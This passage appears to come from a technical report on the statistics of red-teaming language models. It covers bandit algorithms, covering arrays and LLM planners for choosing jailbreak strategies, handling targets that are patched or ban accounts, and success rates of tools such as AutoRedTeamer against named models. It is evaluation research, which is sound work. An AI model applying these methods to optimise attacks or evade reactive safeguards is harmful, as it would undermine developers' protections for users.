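Random attempts can't measure a single strategy this way, since the team will probably never have tried it, but the additive model still allows an estimate. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) adapts ComBand's estimate to data already collected by a fixed policy. The adapted estimate divides by the propensity of the component in each slot rather than that of the whole strategy, adds up the results, and subtracts the number of slots minus one. For six slots filled uniformly at random, this gives the same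 values as ComBand's first attempt. The data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the number of components, 60, rather than the number of strategies, a million.

The estimate can be badly wrong if components interact, as in the example where an attack works only if slots 1 and 2 match. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction* (2024) looks for an estimator that has less variance than weighting whole strategies and doesn't need the additive model.

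Unequal sampling can also help estimate the failure rate when failures are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to make bad responses more common, then reweights the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. In its tests on false statements and flattery, the method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that such an estimate can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces and has a large variance when a few failures carry most of the weight. A red team that reweights results from the strategies it uses most faces the same risks.

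### What a good estimate costs

Random attempts improve the estimate but produce fewer successes. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) study this trade-off for combinatorial bandits in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*. They call a method Pareto optimal if no other method can achieve lower regret without higher estimation error, or lower estimation error without higher regret, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They prove that a method is Pareto optimal exactly when the worst-case error times the square root of the regret stays roughly constant as the campaign grows.

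Their algorithm for full-bandit feedback, MixCombKL, extends CombEXP. At attempt t, it tries a uniformly random strategy with probability 1/(2t^α), and it uses only these random attempts for its final estimates. The setting α lies between 0 and ½, and a higher value means less exploration. The table applies this rule to 10,000 attempts in the running example, counting only the successes lost on the random attempts.

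| α | Random attempts | Successes lost on them | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,296 | 0.28 points |
| ¼ | 667 | 173 | 0.77 points |
| ½ | 100 | 26 | 1.98 points |

In each row, the standard error times the square root of the lost successes is about 10, so to halve the error, the team has to give up four times as many successes. Raising α above ½ would save few successes, because the regret from ordinary learning already grows as √T.

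Assuming the additive model, Xie and colleagues bound the error in the estimated difference between any two strategies, which is a harder task than estimating an average. Each component scores between 0 and 1 in their units, so two strategies in the running example can differ by at most 6. With α = 0 and 95% confidence, however, the error bound after 10,000 attempts is about 530. Their experiment with MixCombKL also used only 56 strategies. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the trade-off scales than for predicting the accuracy of a particular campaign. Seeing a separate result for each component would improve the trade-off by a factor of √(d/m), or about 3.2 here, entirely through better estimates.

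### What to record

Chouldechova and colleagues found that detailed logs are often essential for correcting a comparison afterwards, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't enough. For an adaptive campaign, the report should include:

- The strategy set, with any rules about which components can go together, and the pool of test requests.
- The number of attempts, and whether the team fixed it in advance or stopped because of a result.
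- The judge and its error rates for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the recorded rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.
- The algorithm and its settings, including the amount of exploration.
- For every attempt, the strategy, its propensity, the outcome, and whether the choice was purely random.

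The report can then give the campaign's raw success rate as a description of what happened, and the corrected rate as an estimate for a stated mix of strategies. Real attackers don't choose uniformly from a million strategies, so a corrected rate of 4% under an equal mix isn't the chance that an attacker's next attempt will succeed. The corrected rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, if the team uses the same mix and requests for both and corrects for any difference in the judge's errors.

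## What if the target changes during the campaign?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a strategy's success probability stays constant throughout the campaign. But developers often want to fix what a red team finds as soon as possible. When a US government team found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. After a patch like this, some success probabilities drop suddenly and then stay constant until the next patch. Bandit researchers call such a target piecewise-stationary.

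A safeguard may also react to the red team's attempts. OpenAI has banned accounts for suspicious activity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, and Anthropic added filters to Doumbouya and colleagues' account when it noticed their experiments. The target is then an adaptive adversary, because the attacks the red team tries now affect which ones will work later.

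The developer may also replace the whole model with a new version. The red team then has a new task, but it starts with prior knowledge, because some strategies that worked on the old version probably still work.

### When low regret means little

The guarantees of Exp3 and ComBand still hold when success probabilities change, but they only compare the red team with the single strategy that would have done best over the whole campaign. That may be a low standard when patches keep blocking attacks that used to work.

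Regret compares the algorithm with the best single strategy, but when the target reacts, this comparison ignores how the target would have responded to that strategy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can then have low regret just because its own actions made every alternative fail. Suppose the first attempt gets the red team's account banned and the other 9,999 attempts all fail. No strategy would have worked on a banned account, so the regret is at most 1, even if a strategy that avoided the ban would have succeeded 3,000 times. Maiti and colleagues' high-probability bound holds against a reacting target, but it limits only this kind of regret.

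### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the red team's successes with those it would have had if it had used one strategy throughout and the target had reacted to that. Write pₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the success probability of attempt t after a given sequence of strategies. The policy regret is

max over y of Σₜ pₜ(y, …, y) − E[Σₜ pₜ(x₁, …, xₜ)].

In the example of the banned account, it is about 3,000.

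No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every target that reacts to earlier attempts. Arora and colleagues prove this with a target whose behavior depends only on the first attempt. All later attempts fail if the red team opens with one particular strategy, and succeed otherwise. An algorithm that opens with that strategy with probability p loses about pT successes on average over T attempts. If it chooses its opening uniformly from a million strategies, p is tiny, but the argument also works when every opening except one leads to failure. A random opening would then almost certainly make all later attempts fail, while the best fixed strategy would succeed every time.

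Learning is possible if the target's response depends only on the current attempt and the m before it. Arora and colleagues' method is to use each strategy for a block of τ attempts in a row, with τ larger than m, and give the bandit algorithm the block's average result as though it were a single outcome. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J attempts is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

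τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret over T/τ choices, each of which affects τ attempts. The second accounts for the first m attempts of each block, when the target is still reacting to the previous strategy. The last covers an incomplete final block.

If the red team knows that a safeguard's response depends on the last ten attempts, it can ignore the first ten results of each block, which lets it use ComBand's guarantee for oblivious adversaries. For a million attempts in the running example, the best block length is about 34, and the bound is about 0.88 lost successes per attempt, compared with 0.10 against a target that doesn't react.

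If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows as √T, the method gives policy regret that grows as T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when each change of strategy loses one success. This might happen if a safeguard blocked the first attempt after every change.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate for that case, up to a constant, and showed that keeping one strategy for each whole block isn't optimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a block and gives more weight to results close to a switch. Outcomes just before and just after a switch are likely to share any drift in the target, so comparing them largely cancels the drift. With ten strategies and a million attempts, the improvement is a factor of about five, ignoring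 constants.

A red team that knows the form of the target's reaction can do much better. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (Adams, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) studies health workers who choose which patients to visit, where frequent visits make a patient less responsive and a break restores the effect. The algorithm's regret grows only as log T, but it needs a known formula for how each patient's state changes and a separate outcome for each patient. Red teams rarely have either. None of these positive results covers a permanent ban, because its effect never ends. A developer who commissions the campaign can avoid that problem by exempting the test accounts from bans.

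### Swap regret

Swap regret is a stricter measure than ordinary regret. It compares the red team's results with what the team would have achieved by replacing each strategy, every time it was used, with the best substitute in hindsight. Suppose the team used strategy A for the first 5,000 attempts and C for the next 5,000, succeeding 10% of the time with each. B would have succeeded 30% of the time in the first half and never in the second, while D would have never succeeded in the first half and succeeded 30% of the time in the second. Using either B or D throughout would have produced 1,500 successes instead of 1,000, so the ordinary regret is 500. Replacing A with B and C with D would have produced 3,000, so the swap regret is 2,000.

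In February 2026, *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* presented the first algorithm for combinatorial bandits whose swap-regret bound grows with the number of strategies, N, only as a power of log N. An earlier bound grew as N√T, where T is the number of attempts. With a million strategies and a million attempts, that allows a billion lost successes, which is more than the number of attempts, so the bound guarantees nothing.

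Swaps can beat the best single strategy only if the algorithm's propensities change over time. The new algorithm therefore combines several learners that rarely update, each on a different time scale, and follows one of them at random on each attempt. Its swap regret is at most 45·T·log(d log T)/log T. Dividing by T gives the loss per attempt in the running example:

| Attempts | Ignoring the constant | With the constant |
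|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 22 |
| 10¹² | 0.27 | 12 |

An attempt can lose at most one success, so the full bound is useless at all these sizes and stays useless until about 10²⁰⁰ attempts. The recommended settings don't work at a million attempts either, because the fastest learner would restart only after about 10²⁶ attempts and the formula for the number of learners gives zero.

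The paper also gives a lower bound on swap regret of order T/log⁶T, which rules out any algorithm whose swap regret grows as a fixed power of T below 1 and depends on N only through powers of log N. The bound applies only when strategies have at least d^(12/13) components. In the running example that is about 44 of the 60, but strategies there have six. The bound also covers only campaigns of up to exp(c·d^(1/14)) attempts for some constant c, which is about four attempts in the example if c is 1. It therefore doesn't rule out a much better algorithm for the running example.

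Swap regret doesn't solve the problem of targets that react, because it too uses the outcomes that occurred. Arora and colleagues define a policy version of swap regret and show that their block method works for it, but the February result assumes an oblivious adversary.

### Restarting after a patch

If the target is patched only occasionally, the red team can discard results from before each patch. Research on changing targets usually measures dynamic regret, which compares the strategy used in each attempt with the best strategy at that moment.

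If the developer announces its patches, the team can restart the algorithm after each one. Three evenly spaced patches double a √T regret bound, because they split the campaign into four shorter ones, each with half the original bound. The loss can be larger in practice. In the running example, the team needed 5,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of finding the best strategy. If a patch arrives halfway through a campaign of 10,000 attempts and the team restarts from scratch, the team will spend the whole campaign exploring.

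When patches are unannounced, the team has to detect them. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary bandit algorithm with a change detector and scheduled forced probes. One of the paper's detectors splits a strategy's results at every possible point and restarts the algorithm if the averages before and after any split differ too much. Suppose the leading strategy has succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts when a patch stops it from working. With the paper's practical threshold for a campaign of 10,000 attempts, the detector would detect the change after about 44 failures in a row.

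An improvement in an unused component is much harder to notice. Suppose an update accidentally turns an ordinary component into a good one. If one attempt in five is random, the team tests that component about once in 50 attempts. Distinguishing its new success rate from its old one with 95% confidence takes at least 109 uses, or about 5,400 attempts.

The forced probes are meant to catch such changes. When the team sees only one result per strategy, a gain in one component could hide a loss in another. Gerogiannis and colleagues therefore probe enough strategies to determine every difference that can be learned from these results, which takes 55 strategies in the running example. If the team saw a separate result for each component, ten strategies would be enough, because they could cover all 60 components.

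Their guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. With N changes, the bound grows as √((N + 1)T). *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that some growth of this kind is unavoidable even when each component returns its own result.

The theoretical schedule is too slow for a real campaign. In the running example, a schedule designed for a campaign of 10,000 attempts would repeat the 55 probes only after about 126,000 attempts. In experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues also monitored the results of the algorithm's own choices, which often revealed a change sooner. Their method had lower regret than the competing methods in a test with 56 strategies and a single result per attempt, but the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. For a strategy that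 succeeds 30% of the time, a 0-or-1 outcome has a standard deviation of 0.46, so detecting a change of the same size would take about 21 times as many attempts.

MASTER, an earlier restart method, had the same problem more severely. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that MASTER's change detection was ineffective in campaigns of up to at least 1.24 billion rounds. *DARLING* (2026) later reported an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound.

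### Forgetting gradually

A sliding window uses only the most recent results, so the team doesn't need to detect changes. But the team never has more evidence than the window holds, even if the target stays the same. With random attempts and a window of 2,000 results, each component has about 200 uses, and the team has only about an even chance of picking the good component in all six slots.

Discounting gives each result slightly less weight with every new attempt. A discount of 0.1% per attempt gives estimates about as precise as a window of 2,000 attempts, but each old result fades gradually instead of being dropped all at once. For both methods, the best setting depends on how often the target changes, which the team usually doesn't know.

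Discounting is better suited to rapid, continuous change. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared their detector with a discounting method that received the true amount of change in advance. The detector did better when the target drifted slowly, but discounting did better in two of three settings when it drifted fast.

### Starting with a new version

When the model is updated, the team needs to partly restart the campaign. It can begin by retesting its previous best strategy. If that strategy still works 30% of the time, at least one of 20 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

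Thompson sampling can use the old results more fully by building them into its prior. Suppose the team thinks the old best component in each slot has a 90% chance of still being the best, independently of the other slots, with the remaining 10% split equally among the other nine. Russo and Van Roy's bound on lost successes over 10,000 attempts then falls from about 1,950 to about 950. This improvement depends on the 90% being realistic. Attack choices transferred between models have sometimes worked almost as well as before and sometimes much worse, so a cautious team would use a wider prior and keep some random attempts.

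### When results arrive late

Red teams often run many attempts in parallel, so the algorithm has to choose new strategies before earlier results arrive. UCB1 chooses the same strategy for every attempt until a result comes back. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each attempt, which spreads its choices across strategies.

van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback*, show that the cost of delay can be separated from the cost of seeing only one result. With a constant delay of D attempts, their bound for linear bandits, which include the additive model, has an extra term of about √(DT). For a delay of 100 in a campaign of 10,000, that is about 1,000 lost successes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result assumes that the target doesn't react to the attempts.

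Delay matters less if the target stays fixed. For linear bandits with a fixed target, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows that receiving results in B batches multiplies the usual regret bound by about T^(1/B), where T is the number of attempts. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, that factor is 100 for two batches but only 2.8 for nine. Even two batches can work well in practice. In the running example, the two-batch schedule of 5,000 random attempts followed by the apparent best strategy yields about 1,700 successes.

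Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if success probabilities can change arbitrarily, every algorithm risks a regret of order T/B, where T is the number of attempts and B is the number of batches, because it can't respond to a change until the current batch ends. In a campaign of 10,000 attempts, this would put about 1,000 successes at risk with 10 batches and about 100 with 100 batches.

A red team can avoid much of this risk if the developer agrees to release patches only between batches. Every attempt in a batch then targets the same version, and the team knows when to restart. Ordinary regret is meaningful within each batch, but it remains a poor measure of the whole campaign because the patches still depend on what the team found.

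## When do simpler ways of choosing strategies do as well?

The simplest method is to pick strategies at random. Its chance of finding a good one depends on the share of strategies that are good, and hardly at all on the total number. If 1% of strategies work well, 300 random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), even among the trillion strategies of a twelve-slot campaign.

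The red team also has to notice the good strategy. Suppose the good 1% succeed 30% of the time and the rest 4%. A randomly chosen strategy then has a 0.3% chance of being good and succeeding on its first attempt, so the team has to try about 1,000 strategies once each to have a 95% chance of seeing a good one succeed. About 40 weaker strategies would also succeed. The team could retest all 43 or so successful strategies 20 times each, which takes 860 attempts. Good strategies would average six successes in the retest, and weaker ones fewer than one. The whole search takes under 1,900 attempts.

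Formal guarantees require far more attempts. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) assumes nothing about how success rates vary across arms. Its bound for finding an arm at most ten percentage points worse than the top 1%, with 95% confidence, is about 138,000 attempts, ignoring constants.

In the running example, 1,270 of the million strategies succeed at least 20% of the time, so trying about 2,360 random strategies gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one strategy works, neither random search nor any other method has a realistic chance of finding it.

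### A bandit on a random sample

The red team can draw a random sample of strategies and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on that sample alone, instead of trying each random strategy once. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, worked out how large the sample should be.

Suppose the arms' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of m random arms falls short of 1 by about 1/m, which loses about T/m successes over T attempts. Trying out the m arms loses a further number roughly proportional to m. The total loss is lowest when m is around √T, or 100 arms for 10,000 attempts. Bayati and colleagues prove that an upper-confidence-bound algorithm run on a random sample of about √T arms has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do better when there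 are more than about √T arms. The result holds even if the arms outnumber the attempts.

Attack strategies are unlikely to be spread so conveniently. In the running example, the best of 100 random strategies succeeds about 15% of the time on average. Even using the best of the 100 for every attempt would produce only about 1,520 successes in 10,000 attempts.

| Method, with 10,000 attempts | Expected successes |
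|---|---|
| Random choice throughout | 400 |
| ComBand with its theoretical settings | 660 |
| Bandit on 100 random strategies | at most 1,520 |
| 5,000 random attempts, then the best component in each slot | 1,700 |
| The best strategy throughout | 3,000 |

A sample of 1,000 strategies would usually contain a better one, with a success rate of about 19%, but the bandit would have only ten attempts per strategy to find it.

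Bayati and colleagues also cover cases where good arms are rarer. If the share of arms within ε of the best shrinks as ε^β, the lowest achievable regret grows as T^(β/(β+1)). An even spread has β = 1. In the running example, 1,270 strategies are within 9.6 percentage points of the best and only 55 are within 4.8, which gives a β of about 4.5. Ignoring constants, the lowest achievable regret over 10,000 attempts is then about 1,900 lost successes, compared with 100 for an even spread.

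*Bandits with many optimal arms* (De Heide, Cheshire and colleagues, 2021) considers a pool in which a share p* of the arms are equally good and all others are worse by at least Δ. The best achievable regret is roughly ln T/(p*Δ), so 1/p* takes the place of the number of arms. With a gap of 20 points and 10,000 attempts, this is about 460 lost successes if 10% of strategies are good. If only 1% are good, the formula gives 4,600, although choosing a strategy exactly 20 points worse on every attempt would lose only 2,000. The algorithm has to know p*, or at least a lower limit for it, in advance, and the paper proves that no algorithm can adapt to an unknown p* without losing this rate. A team that only wants to name a good strategy at the end doesn't need to know p*.

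Surprisingly, a greedy algorithm did best in Bayati and colleagues' simulations, though it explored only by trying each arm in the sample once. When many arms are good, dropping one after some bad luck does little harm because another is nearly as good. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) recommends the method as a standard baseline when several arms are close to the best, but leaves open how well it performs in combinatorial bandits.

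The greedy algorithm would work badly in the running example. After one attempt with each of 100 strategies, only about four would have a success. The algorithm would never return to the others, whose averages would be zero, because a strategy with one success always has an average above zero. The proof for success-or-failure outcomes relies on arms that succeed nearly every time, and few strategies do so against a well-defended target.

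### Covering every pair

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that fail only under particular combinations of settings. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values for any two settings appears at least once. Larger arrays cover every combination of three or more. In the running example, any two slots have 100 possible pairs of components, and each strategy contains only one of them, so the list needs at least 100 strategies.

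According to NIST, the US standards agency, nobody knows the smallest possible size of most covering arrays, but 121 strategies are enough here. The slots are numbered 0 to 5, and each has ten real components, numbered 0 to 9, and a dummy, numbered 10. Each of the 121 ways to choose two numbers a and b from 0 to 10 gives one strategy, which has component a + jb in slot j, starting again from 0 after 10. Because 11 is prime, the components in any two slots determine a and b, so each pair of components from different slots appears exactly once. Any real component from the same slot can then replace each dummy.

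If one particular pair always makes an attack succeed, these 121 strategies will find it, whereas random choice needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. But a pair that only sometimes works may fail the one time it appears, so the team has to go through the list several times. The table shows how many attempts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one success, assuming that only one pair works and that it works at the given rate whatever fills the other slots.

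| Success rate of the pair | Smallest conceivable array | Array of 121 strategies | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 121 | 299 |
| 50% | 500 | 605 | 598 |
| 20% | 1,400 | 1,694 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 5,900 | 7,139 | 5,990 |

At a success rate of 20%, even the smallest conceivable array needs 14 repetitions, and random choice needs only 7% more attempts than that array. The 121-strategy array needs more attempts than random choice.

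Repeating the same list also makes the successes hard to interpret. In an array of 100 strategies, each pair appears in only one strategy, so every success comes from that same strategy and any of its 15 pairs could be responsible. Under random choice, two successes usually come from different strategies, and there is about a 66% chance that they share only the responsible pair. The team can get the same benefit from a covering array by shuffling the component numbers before each repetition.

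*Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) studies arrays that include every combination several times and recommends them for systems whose responses vary. Repeating the coverage can take relatively few extra tests when there are many settings. With 2,000 settings of seven values each, the paper's upper bound for covering every six-way combination once is about 6.0 million tests, and covering each one ten times raises it to only 9.1 million. With six slots there is much less room to reduce the number of tests, because covering each pair 14 times takes at least 14 × 100 strategies.

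An attack that needs three particular components is harder for both methods. A three-way array has at least 1,000 strategies. If the combination works 20% of the time, the array needs 14 repetitions, or at least 14,000 attempts, and random choice needs about 15,000. A campaign of 10,000 random attempts would still have an 86% chance of at least one success.

Arcuri and Briand (2012), in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing*, reached similar conclusions for ordinary software. They found that random testing becomes as effective as combinatorial testing as the number of features grows, and that even a few random tests have some chance of finding a fault, however many features must interact to cause it. But random testing can do arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing when rules forbid some combinations, because a pair of components may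 then appear in very few of the permitted strategies. A red team with such rules could draw those strategies more often by using weight pushing with unequal edge weights.

Covering arrays depend on failures having simple causes. NIST lists a 2004 study of faults in a large database system as the empirical justification for the approach. But *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) found that, in tests on industrial control software for trains, two-way arrays caught only 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, and four-way arrays caught 60%.

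If the components' effects simply add up, as in the running example, covering pairs helps very little. A balanced list cancels the effects of the other slots exactly rather than only on average, but those effects account for less than 3% of the noise in a single outcome.

### Covering arrays on language models

A search for covering arrays applied to language models found robustness tests but no attack campaigns. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) reordered the answers to multiple-choice questions and checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo still chose the same answer. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six of these are enough to put any three answers in every possible order. For several questions, at least half of the reordered versions changed the model's response.

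In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) make a direct comparison with random choice. They gave four vision-language models 1,500 questions about images, adding flaws such as blur in the image and typing errors in the question. They used five kinds of image flaw and five kinds of text flaw, each at four strengths, so each question had 400 combinations of an image flaw and a text flaw. They ran all the combinations and counted a question as vulnerable if the model handled every flaw separately but failed on at least one combination. They then asked how many vulnerable questions a tester would have found by trying only 25 combinations per question.

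| Which 25 combinations to test | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 40–46% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51–57% |
| Strongest flaws first | 61–68% |
| Those that most often broke other models | 66–80% |

These conditions suit covering arrays, because the models ran without deliberate randomness and about 90% of the failures on two models recurred in a second run. The arrays beat random choice, but starting with the strongest flaws worked better. Results from other models helped most when tests were few. With ten combinations per question, using these results identified about 70% of the vulnerable questions on the two Qwen models, compared with about 30% when starting with the strongest flaws. Collecting the results from scratch would take at least 327,000 model calls, so this method makes sense mainly for a team that already has them.

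### Group testing

Group testing finds a few active items among many by testing them in pools. It works in blood screening because one infected sample makes the whole pool positive. Under the ideal rule in *Group Testing* (2019), a test is positive if at least one item in the pool is active and negative otherwise, so a negative result clears the whole pool.

*Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) reports that group testing can find k active items among p in about k·log₂(p/k) tests when tests are error-free and active items are rare. For ten active items among 1,000, that is about 66 tests, compared with 1,000 if each item is tested separately.

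Suppose exactly one of the 60 components always makes an attack succeed. Ten strategies can include every component once, so one of the ten must succeed. The team can then find the component in at most three more tests, each time replacing half of the remaining candidates with inactive components and checking whether the strategy still works. This takes at most 13 attempts in total. Six would be enough if a strategy could combine any set of components, but it can hold only one per slot.

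Real attacks probably break the rule in several ways. In the running example, adding one good component to five ordinary ones raises the success rate from 1.2% to only 6%, so a failure is very weak evidence that any component is inactive. When an attack requires a matching pair, neither component is active alone. A component can also spoil an attack that would otherwise work, so a pool with an active component may still be negative.

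The conjunctive model, where one failed hurdle stops the attack, fits better if we call weak components "active" and count a failed attack as a positive test. But 54 of the 60 components are weak, so nearly every pool would contain several. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a constant share of n items is active and tests make mistakes, the number of tests needed is proportional to n ln n. Testing each item separately, with enough repetitions to overcome the mistakes, also takes on the order of n ln n tests, so pooling reduces the number of tests by at most a constant factor.

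### Language models as planners

Many recent red-teaming systems let a language model decide what to try next. An example is AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, built around a library of about a dozen attacks. The planner can apply several of them to the same request, one after another. It has a memory with three kinds of information:

- each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, along with success rates for combinations
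- similar earlier requests, found by comparing embeddings, and the attacks that worked on them
- the attacks already applied to the current request

The planner reads this record, picks the next attack and writes down its reason. It is instructed to balance combinations that have worked against ones it has rarely tried, but no formula sets the balance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the share of requests on which each method succeeded, with the average number of language-model calls per request in brackets.

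| Target | AutoRedTeamer | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% (14) | 60% (26) | 67% (8) |
| GPT-4o | 69% (16) | 53% (27) | 76% (6) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% (9) | 81% (25) | 96% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% (12) | 4% (25) | 2% (258) |

PAIR has a language model rewrite a single attack repeatedly. AutoDAN-Turbo develops its own strategies beforehand, which took 60,000 further calls, while AutoRedTeamer's preparation took 82. AutoRedTeamer made fewer calls than PAIR but took longer, at 1.1 minutes per request compared with 0.4.

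The researchers also changed how the system selects attacks on GPT-4o. Without the memory, its success rate fell from 69% to 43%, and with random selection it fell to 12%, even though both versions made more calls. Past success rates therefore seem to help a lot. But the figure for random selection is oddly low, since two fixed templates in the library succeeded on 37% and 39% of the requests by themselves. Random sequences may often combine attacks that interfere with one another. If so, part of the planner's advantage comes from avoiding bad combinations, and a few simple rules might do that too.

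Zhou and colleagues tested the ten best combinations from the memory separately on HarmBench, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target. The best, a fixed pair of attacks, succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 82% for the whole planner. The pair's figure is slightly inflated because it is the highest of ten. Even so, once the planner had found this pair, choosing a different attack for each request brought no visible gain on this target. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Thompson sampling or another bandit on the same library, so the results don't show whether a language model uses the success rates better than a simple formula would.

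The paper gives no guarantee about regret or coverage. A planner could abandon a good attack after two unlucky failures, and nothing in the method ensures that it will try that attack again. The system also doesn't record the probability of each choice, so the team can't use propensities to correct the campaign's success rate. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) points out that planners that rely on past cases may retrieve misleading ones, and that it is often unclear how much any one choice contributed to a success. ComBand has the second problem too, but corrects for it if the additive model holds.

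Adding explicit exploration to a planner is easy. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes ARMs, an agent that chooses among more than ten strategies and explores with an ε-greedy rule. If such a rule picks uniformly at random from ten strategies 10% of the time, each strategy always has at least a 1% chance of being picked.

### Choosing a method

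Random search with retests is usually enough for a team that just needs a strategy that works, if good strategies are common enough. In T attempts, random search has a 95% chance of at least one success with a good strategy if the share of good strategies times their success rate is at least 3/T. With 10,000 attempts and a success rate of 30%, at least one strategy in 1,000 has to be good. If good strategies are rarer, the team needs a method that learns from similar strategies. In published experiments, random choice also came close to the bandits when most strategies worked.

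When components mostly contribute separately, comparing them within each slot makes the best use of random attempts. The team can also use the same log to find a strong pair, but with a tenth as much evidence as for a single component, or a strong combination of three, with a hundredth as much. Covering arrays are worth the effort when a combination works nearly every time, or when the team has to show that it tried every pair.

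With 200 random attempts in the running example, a good component would average 1.7 successes and an ordinary one 0.7, a difference too small to tell them apart. A team with so few attempts would do better to run a bandit on a short list of complete strategies. It could use results from earlier models or a language model's knowledge of attacks to choose the list.

A planner's extra calls add little to the cost of an attempt that is a long conversation a person then reviews. If an attempt is a single cheap call, a planner that makes one call of its own each time could halve the number of attempts the team can afford. It would then have to double the success rate per attempt to produce as many successes as random choice.
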